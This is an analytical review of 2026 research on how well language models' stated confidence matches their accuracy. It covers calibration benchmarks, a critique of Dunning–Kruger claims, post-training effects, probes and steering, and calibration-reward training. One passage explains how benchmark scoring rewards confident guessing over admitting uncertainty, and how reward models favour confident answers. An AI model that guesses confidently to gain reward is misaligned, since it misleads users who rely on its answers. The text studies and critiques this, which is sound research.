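An overall figure for overconfidence depends on how many hard questions the test contains. GPT-4o got 93.1% of the SAT-EN questions right with a mean confidence of 79.4%, and 36.0% of the LSAT-AR puzzles right with a mean confidence of 85.6%. If it performed the same way on a test that mixed the two sets, it would appear underconfident overall if the test had few LSAT-AR puzzles and overconfident if it had many.

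| Test | SAT-EN questions | LSAT-AR puzzles | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 90 | 10 | 87.4 | 80.0 | −7.4 |
| Half hard | 50 | 50 | 64.6 | 82.5 | +17.9 |

Depending on the mix of easy and hard questions, one researcher would report that GPT-4o is underconfident and another that it is overconfident. With 22 puzzles in the test, its average overconfidence would be almost zero, although its confidence would still be 14 points too low on the easy questions and 50 points too high on the hard ones. A claim that models are overconfident on average therefore applies only to the particular set of questions tested.

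The studies differ in how they asked for confidence as well as in difficulty. All three tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on easy tests its confidence was lower when it had to give a probability for every option. Michael and colleagues asked for this on SAT-EN, where Gemini got 98.8% right with 92.7% stated confidence. Ghosh and Panday asked for a single rating on ARC, a set of school science questions, where it got 92.0% right with 99.9% stated confidence. Asking for a probability for every option may lower a model's confidence, as asking for several guesses did in the tests by Tian and colleagues. But Gemini's stated confidence was 98% on LSAT-AR, where it also rated every option, so the format can't fully explain the difference.

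### LifeEval

Sets such as SAT-EN and LSAT-AR differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to change only the difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within a given radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth. A larger radius makes the same guess more likely to be right.

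No actual person has to die for the researchers to score the reply. US government life tables list q_i, the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the probability of surviving to age i is

S_i = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_(a+1)) × … × (1 − q_(i−1)),

and the probability that a guess of k is within r years is

p = Σ_i S_i × q_i,

where i runs from k − r to k + r. Suppose, with invented rates, that the chance of dying is 0.20 at age 90, 0.25 at 91 and 0.30 at 92. For someone who has reached 90, a guess of 91 with a radius of one year covers all three ages. Its probability of being right is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.58. A model that states 0.70 is overconfident by 12 points on this one question, and the figure contains no luck.

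The models guessed ages well. The best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance of being right on average, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 53%. The models' confidence was much less accurate. Their average stated confidence that a guess was within one year of the true age was 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%.

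The researchers also calculated a slope for each model that measures how much its overconfidence rises with difficulty. They define difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. Because the models' guesses were close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the true probability does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

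| Model | Type, according to the paper | Mean confidence (%) | Slope | Figures that are multiples of 5% (%) | Replies with clear use of life-table figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2 | 0.05 | 29.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4 | 0.09 | 18.0 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 53.1 | 0.18 | 90.1 | 0.1 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1 | 0.19 | 69.8 | 50.1 |
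| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8 | 0.33 | 98.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6 | 0.19 | 48.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8 | 0.60 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7 | 0.78 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0 | 0.87 | 99.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9 | 0.94 | 100 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Chat | 79.8 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |

On average, Claude 3 Haiku was about as confident on hard questions as on easy ones. When the true probability fell by 10 points, the chat models' confidence fell by only about 3 (an average slope of 0.73), while the reasoning models' confidence fell by about 8 (an average slope of 0.17).

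The last column comes from a check for memorised data. A model that remembers specific figures from the life tables can calculate the probability without judging its own ability, so Claude Sonnet 4 searched the models' reasoning for such figures. When the researchers kept only replies with no sign of them, the hard–easy effect remained. The advantage of reasoning models became less certain, because DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had only 35 to 45 replies left, and o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41.

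LifeEval also differs from most tests in that its uncertainty is about when a stranger will die. The radius in the question shows how hard the task is. A model that handles this uncertainty well might still be unable to tell whether it has made a mistake in a proof.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including some from early 2026, on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private. There are 50 in each of four categories:

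- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
- Calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The researchers prompted each model to choose one of four options and give a whole-number probability from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess. Each model answered all the questions three times at temperature 1. If a model refused or gave an unusable reply, the researchers recorded a random answer with 25% confidence. This happened most with GPT-5 Nano, on 18.7% of its attempts. Most refusals were on word lookup, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

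The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. The baseline is 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Five models did worse than this, even though they each got more than half of the questions right.

A model with middling accuracy will find it hard to beat the random guesser's score of 0.1875. If it always states its own accuracy, a, it is perfectly calibrated but scores a(1 − a), which is higher (worse) than 0.1875 for any accuracy between 25% and 75%. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 if it always states 70%, and 0.27 if it always states 95%. To beat the random guesser, such a model has to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a fairer baseline, the score each participant would have had by always stating its own accuracy.

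| Participant | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
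| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
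| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the random baseline but beat its own baseline by 0.029, so its confidence carried information. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than a model that states the same confidence every time. Its confidence was nearly always close to 25% or above 80%, and had little to do with whether it was right.

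Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score because Gemini got more questions right, while Claude's confidence was more informative. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude the best-calibrated model, but GPT-5 at standard effort has a slightly lower ECE, and the differences between these models are small compared with the variation between runs. The human volunteer's confidence ratings showed the largest improvement over giving the same confidence for every question. This person had internet access and one minute per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

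The unknowable questions are an exception to the hard–easy effect. They are the hardest in the test, yet the better models were underconfident on them, usually giving 25% confidence but guessing right more often than that. With only 50 such questions, some of the surplus may be luck. Still, these models lowered their confidence when they could only guess. Many models didn't do this on LSAT-AR, perhaps because a wrong solution to a logic puzzle can look as convincing as a right one.

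### Can noise alone produce a hard–easy effect?

Statistical effects can produce apparent overconfidence on hard questions even without a tendency to exaggerate. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes several of these effects in research on people.

One reason a model can look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones is that its stated confidence can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on easy questions and a 5% chance on hard ones, and its stated confidence is randomly 10 points too high or too low, within those limits. On easy questions it states 100% or 85%, which averages 92.5%, below its actual 95%. On hard questions it states 15% or 0%, which averages 7.5%, above its actual 5%.

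Luck in the measured accuracy has a similar effect. Juslin and colleagues imagine four tests, each with a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. By chance, the observed accuracies are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The two tests with 80% look easy and show 5 points of underconfidence, while the two with 70% look hard and show 5 points of overconfidence. This happens because observed accuracy is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. When they corrected studies of two-option trivia questions for luck and for the ends of the scale, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared.

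The effect can also arise when a model can't tell easy questions from hard ones. If it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, its best policy is to state 70% confidence every time. It is then perfectly calibrated overall, but 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* derives the effect in this way for observers' judgements about what they see.

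So noise can produce a hard–easy effect by itself, but these causes explain only a small part of the effect on LifeEval. The life tables give the true probabilities, so luck in measured accuracy plays no role, and the question states the radius. The lower end of the scale does matter at a radius of one year, where the true probability is 9.6%. If confidence varied around that value with a standard deviation of 20 points and couldn't go below zero, it would average about 14%, whereas the models averaged 34%.

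Michael and colleagues nevertheless favour a noise explanation, in the broader sense that confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy and varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. This accurately describes the chat models' results, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3 Haiku's confidence hardly changed with the radius even though the question stated it.

### Four models and the Dunning–Kruger effect

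In 1999, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning reported that people with little skill in a subject tend to overestimate their ability, and argued that the same lack of skill keeps them from noticing. Ghosh and Panday claim to have found a similar pattern in language models. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four sets, for a total of 24,000 trials. The sets were MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; ARC; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text; and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions. They prompted the models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and ran all of them at temperature zero with extended reasoning on.

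| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 99.5 | 0.185 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 86.0 | 0.122 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9 | 97.9 | 0.272 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3 | 95.7 | 0.726 | 0.104 |

The claim depends heavily on Kimi K2, whose reported accuracy is almost certainly wrong. The model scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, or 99 of 1,500 questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 375 right, with a standard deviation of 17. Kimi K2 also scored 3.9% on TriviaQA and 39.3% on MMLU. The developer Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists 85.1% and 87.8% on those tests for the model before it was trained as an assistant. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* lists 89.5% on MMLU for the assistant version. Different prompts can't account for gaps this large,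 so the program that extracted or graded the answers probably failed on many of them. The settings are also unclear, since the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the model as one without extended thinking.

Some of the confidence data can't be right either. Ghosh and Panday report a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku's confidence and interpret it as a sign that the model adjusts to difficulty. But on a scale from 0 to 100 with a mean of 86.0, the largest possible standard deviation is √(86 × 14) = 34.7. For Gemini 2.5 Pro they report 16.1, but the maximum given its mean is 7.1. Either these figures are misprints or the data include confidence values outside the scale.

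Even with flawless data, four models would be too few to show how overconfidence changes with ability. The 24,000 trials make each model's accuracy precise, but the claim depends on comparing models. Ranking the models by ECE gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places. Four of the 24 possible orders fit the claim at least this well, so a match this good would occur by chance one time in six. Without Kimi K2, the best-calibrated of the three remaining models ranks second in accuracy.

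The pattern also follows from arithmetic. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, and all four models stated confidence between 86% and 99.5%. When models state similar confidence, the least accurate one must be the most overconfident, even if it is no worse at judging its answers. If Kruger and Dunning's explanation applied, weaker models would be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but in the table the correlation between confidence and correctness is lowest for the most accurate model.

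Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether statistical artefacts explain the Dunning–Kruger effect in people. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explain the pattern without assuming a special deficit in self-judgement. *Skill and self-knowledge* measured skill on a separate block of trials, so that luck couldn't affect both skill and overestimation, and found that performance drove the effect almost entirely. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, by contrast, argues that such artefacts don't fully explain the effect. A separate block of questions would change little for the four language models, because luck moves their accuracy by only about one point.

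A better test would use many models and also compare each model's calibration between subjects it is good at and subjects it is worse at. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) has data suited to this, covering six models and 37 programming languages. It reports that weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated themselves, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its performance. Six models are still few, and the subtraction problem applies here too.

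### Reasoning, rounding and mathematics

The evidence that reasoning improves models' stated confidence comes mainly from LifeEval, where the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the way the paper groups the models is doubtful. It classifies Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, although that model behaved like a reasoning model on LifeEval and LSAT-AR, and it classifies the two Claude Sonnet models as reasoning models, although they solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles.

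ConfidenceBench offers a cleaner comparison because it tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, and was 0.121 at high effort. Scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so going from low to standard effort probably helped, but going from standard to high made no clear difference. Ghosh and Panday also suggest that reasoning helps, but they never switched it off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated almost 100% confidence every time even though it reasoned before each answer.

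Reasoning models round their confidence figures less than chat models do. On LifeEval, 61% of the reasoning models' figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% of the chat models'. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was 18%, close to the roughly 20% expected from a model that states whole percentages with no preference for round numbers. It probably calculated many of these figures from the life tables, since all of its figures on HaluEval, where there was nothing to calculate, were multiples of 5%.

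Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain errors of 10 or 20 points. Rounding matters most near the top of the scale. A model that rounds this way gives 100% confidence to both an answer with a 2% risk of error and one with a 0.1% risk, and that difference matters to someone who relies on hundreds of answers.

Only ConfidenceBench reports separate results for mathematics, and its 50 questions mostly test careful calculation. One question is to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number. The first root is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. A model that first rounded the root to 29.445 would use 5 and get 107. Nearly all the models did well on these questions and had well-calibrated confidence, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not. The human volunteer got 88% right. MMLU also includes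 mathematics, but Ghosh and Panday report only its total score. None of the three studies tested competition problems or proofs, so the good calibration on ConfidenceBench applies to mathematics that is easy for these models.

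## 2026: why stated confidence runs high, and what training changes

The calibration tests of 2026 measured how far stated confidence differs from accuracy, but they weren't designed in a way that could show why. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the way benchmarks award points, and the model's internal calculations. Much of this work requires access to a model's internal values or to the version that existed before assistant training, so nearly all of it uses open models, most of them small.

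### Post-training and the chat format

A base model has only been through pretraining, which teaches it to predict text. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why this tends to produce good calibration. If a model gave too much probability overall to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training keeps correcting such errors. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, rewards other things, such as answers that people prefer, and has no built-in correction like this.

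Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. To compare each base model with its post-trained version, they gave both the same plain prompt, then also ran the post-trained version with its chat template. The template adds markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. They used the probability of the answer letter as the model's confidence. The table shows averages over six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

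| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8 | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9 | 0.220 |

Post-training caused most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat template added a little. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case. With the template, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.421 and its error rate was 0.419. The two would be about equal if the model gave nearly 100% probability to every answer it picked.

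The researchers also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The average ECE was 0.61 for the post-trained models with the chat template, but it was already 0.39 for the base models. So post-training makes stated confidence less well calibrated, but it can't be the only reason it is too high.

To test whether models favour their own answers, the researchers placed an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model hadn't chosen most of the answers presented as its own. Confidence was still higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases such as "very high". Some of the difference may come from wording, because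 the request for a percentage said "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

The pattern also appeared on GSM8K, where the answers were numbers rather than multiple-choice options, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where the difference was 8 to 22 points. Assistants are known to tend to agree with users, which would lead one to expect the opposite pattern.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend asking for confidence as if the user had supplied the answer. This takes no extra work and reduced calibration error in all their comparisons. But in their main test, anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. Only one of the four options is correct, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn. The researchers saw no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers,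 so the new wording seems to correct the overall level of confidence without making errors easier to find. On easy questions, where many models are underconfident, it could make calibration worse.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues that benchmarks encourage models to answer when they should admit they don't know. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it declines, so even a wild guess raises its expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, including Humanity's Last Exam, score answers only as right or wrong.

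The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3 points and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that would move the break-even point down to two thirds.)

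Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 50% chance on the other 40. If it answers all 100, it will get 74 right and 26 wrong on average. If it answers only the 60 easier ones, it will average 54 right and 6 wrong.

| Scoring rule | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 easier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 otherwise | 74 | 54 |
| 1 point if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | −4 | 36 |

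The penalty reverses the order only if the model can identify which 40 questions to skip. A model that assigns itself a 90% chance of being right on every question would answer them all and score −4. Researchers could test a model's confidence without asking it for a figure by changing t and checking whether it answers a different set of questions.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. A test that ignores confidence doesn't reward a model for stating 95% confidence in a guess instead of 40%. For a more direct cause, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found in 2025 that reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't report an experiment in which penalised scoring changed a model's behaviour,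 so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Confidence signals inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can read these numbers, change them and see how the output changes.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence in wrong answers. They had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they copied the conversation and changed only the answer, replacing it with the correct one. In both versions, they measured how strongly the model preferred high figures (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30). They selected the pairs in which this preference was much stronger after the model's own wrong answer than after the correct one, then traced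 which internal connections accounted for the difference.

Removing a small set of connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high confidence figures. Within each model, mostly the same components were responsible across different sets of questions. Further tests with substituted answers indicated that these components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. This looks more like a general bias towards high figures than a mistaken judgement about each answer.

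*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for models that work with images as well as text. As the researchers hid more of a model's reasoning on mathematics problems, its stated confidence fell only modestly, then rose again when they hid all of the reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the push by subtracting a multiple of the average difference from the components' activations, a technique called steering. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a strength of 0.5 and to 0.020 at 0.6. The Brier score improved from 0.495 to 0.146 at 0.5 but rose to 0.161 at 0.6. Since calibration error kept falling, the worse Brier score at 0.6 means that the stronger setting made confidence less informative about which answers were right.

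Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open families. To measure accuracy, they had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded its success rate. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict that rate before the model began its answer. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate.

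They fitted another probe to predict the confidence the model would state if asked only for that. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations along one probe's direction would barely change the other probe's output.

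This doesn't prove that the two signals are unrelated, because different sets of weights can predict the same thing about equally well. The researchers acknowledge this. They also compared groups of ten directions for each signal and found them almost as far apart as random groups. But when they defined each direction as the average activations for high confidence or accuracy minus the average for low, the similarity reached 0.26.

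With the same subtraction method, the similarity fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence figure and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging it. That explanation doesn't fit their experiment well, because the prompt asked for the confidence figure before the solution, and they read the activations before the model had written anything. The expectation of having to solve the problem may still matter.

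Miao and Ungar also used the probe to correct stated confidence. For each question, they took the probe's estimate of the success rate and steered the model until it stated roughly that figure. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare average confidence with the success rate on each question, so they don't measure whether the model can tell its right attempts from its wrong ones on the same question. The estimates came from the probe, which the researchers had trained on graded answers, so anyone with access to the model's activations could read them from the probe without steering the model.

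### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also make a model state better figures without a separate probe. One method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wang and colleagues studied a reward that combines correctness with the Brier penalty:

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 0.9 loses 0.81, and a wrong one with 0.1 loses only 0.01. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

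p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

The best confidence to state is therefore p, which gives a reward of p². Because this reward rises with accuracy, a model can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward on mathematics problems, calibration improved (ECE fell) but discrimination didn't (AUROC didn't rise). They trace the lack of improvement in discrimination to the high confidence that models state before training. On a large set of mathematics problems, three recent open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and even their wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so a model that almost never states low confidence has little chance to learn when to do so.

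They show this with a simplified model that chooses among fixed confidence figures. If it states figure i with probability π_i, the pressure to state it more often is

π_i × (u_i − J),

where u_i is the expected reward for that figure and J is the average over all the figures it might state. Suppose the chance of being right is 0.2, and the model states 0.9 in 98% of attempts and 0.2 in the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.65 for stating 0.9 and 0.16 for stating 0.2, so the lower figure is much better. But the pressure towards it is only 0.02 × 0.48 = 0.0096. If the model stated each figure half the time, the pressure would be 0.5 × 0.245 = 0.12, almost 13 times as strong.

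The trained model's confidence also fell too little on harder problems. Its average accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Before reinforcement learning starts, Wang and colleagues train the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with their mixed target, the average of the success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, to avoid imitating mistakes. The researchers report better calibration and discrimination, at similar accuracy, with five kinds of reinforcement learning across 16 benchmarks.

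Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found the same shortage of low confidence figures in a preregistered experiment. Cacioli wanted to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in one attempt, a confidence that reflected how often it answered correctly in ten. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by the number that were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to train only on questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

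That filter left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets. After training, the model stated its top confidence figures more often than before, in 98.4% of answers, and its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The rules Cacioli had set in advance required stopping the project after this result.

In an unplanned step, Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come merely from practice with the format. Almost all of the new model's confidence figures were either 5% or 95%, each about half the time. Answers with 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time, and those with 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Mean confidence was therefore close to accuracy, but the individual figures were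 about 17 points too extreme in each direction.

Accuracy was 49.7%, again much lower than before training. It had fallen just as far with the filter, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. The rescue needs replication because it was an unplanned result from one small model.

The targets come from counting correct answers, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as self-consistency and says they don't depend on an outside source of correct answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has perfect agreement but gets a target of 5%, so the training taught success rates, which are more informative than agreement. The paper's comparison figure, an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, also comes from counting correct answers. A user with a new question could measure only how often the answers agree.

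### Accuracy or agreement?

A model that learns its success rate from graded examples might be learning a general ability to notice its own errors, or it might be learning which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. To find out, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. As Kadavath and colleagues had done in 2022, the researchers read the prediction from an extra output and tested it on topics outside the training set.

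They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For M options, they defined output consistency as

1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A prediction that follows accuracy should be low on this question, and one that follows consistency should be high.

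Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the new output's correlation with accuracy was 0.73. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The reverse was true in medicine (0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency), where the test covered different specialities from the training. The medical predictions never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower because it reliably chose a wrong option.

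The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Also, the less an individual question resembled the training examples, the closer the prediction was to consistency. During training, the predictions began to track consistency early and accuracy only later. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can detect how consistent its answers are in any subject, but needs training examples to learn where its consistent answers are wrong.

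Miao and Ungar's experiments don't conflict with those of Yax and colleagues, although their conclusions sound opposed. Miao and Ungar attribute bad stated confidence to a failure to use knowledge that the model already has. They trained and tested their accuracy probe on separate questions from the same benchmarks, where Yax and colleagues would also expect a prediction to follow accuracy. They tested transfer between benchmarks only with the direction for stated confidence, so their results don't show whether the accuracy probe transfers too.

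Their correlation of 0.80 with accuracy doesn't rule out consistency as the source either. In medicine, Yax and colleagues' predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but followed consistency more closely. Accuracy and consistency are hard to separate because the answers a capable model gives consistently are usually right. Researchers could train a probe on one subject and test it on another, using only questions that the model always answers the same way. Consistency would be the same for every question, so an AUROC well above 0.5 would be evidence of a more general accuracy signal.

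The confidence estimator in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), which also reads a model's activations, had a higher AUROC than stated confidence trained by reinforcement learning. The gap was 0.161 on questions like those in the estimator's training set, but only 0.078 on other benchmarks. With longer training, the estimator's Brier score on the other benchmarks worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. Internal signals can therefore be more informative than a trained model's stated confidence even in a new subject, but some of what the estimator learns applies only to familiar questions. This fits the finding that accuracy tracking develops late and remains limited to familiar kinds of questions.

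Yax and colleagues report discouraging results for steady errors. Outside familiar subjects, the trained model expressed high confidence on many questions for which it consistently chose a wrong option. Checking whether repeated attempts agree fails in the same cases, so a trained confidence figure may remove the need for extra attempts without catching the errors they miss. Good calibration doesn't rule out this problem, because a model can be well calibrated by always stating its average accuracy.

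Graded examples from the user's own subject can help by showing the model where the answers it gives consistently tend to be wrong. Without such examples, finding the errors it repeats requires outside evidence, such as a program's calculation or a reliable source.

Yax and colleagues didn't test large models or questions that require reasoning. A model working through a mathematics problem can sometimes check its result by another method, which it can't do when it is recalling a medical fact in one step. It's still an open question whether training teaches models to use such checks when they state their confidence.

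## November 2026: Google DeepMind's test of easy questions asked repeatedly

Models also make errors on questions that most people find easy. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 such questions about text and images, for example how many mugs in a picture have no steam. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and measured how often a model is right on every attempt at a question and at three close variants of it. They say few benchmarks for leading models test either repetition or variants, and that they know of none that tests both on basic text and image tasks. *VAR-MATH* had already multiplied success rates across versions of a problem, but it covered competition mathematics and required only one success per version.

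### How the researchers chose the questions

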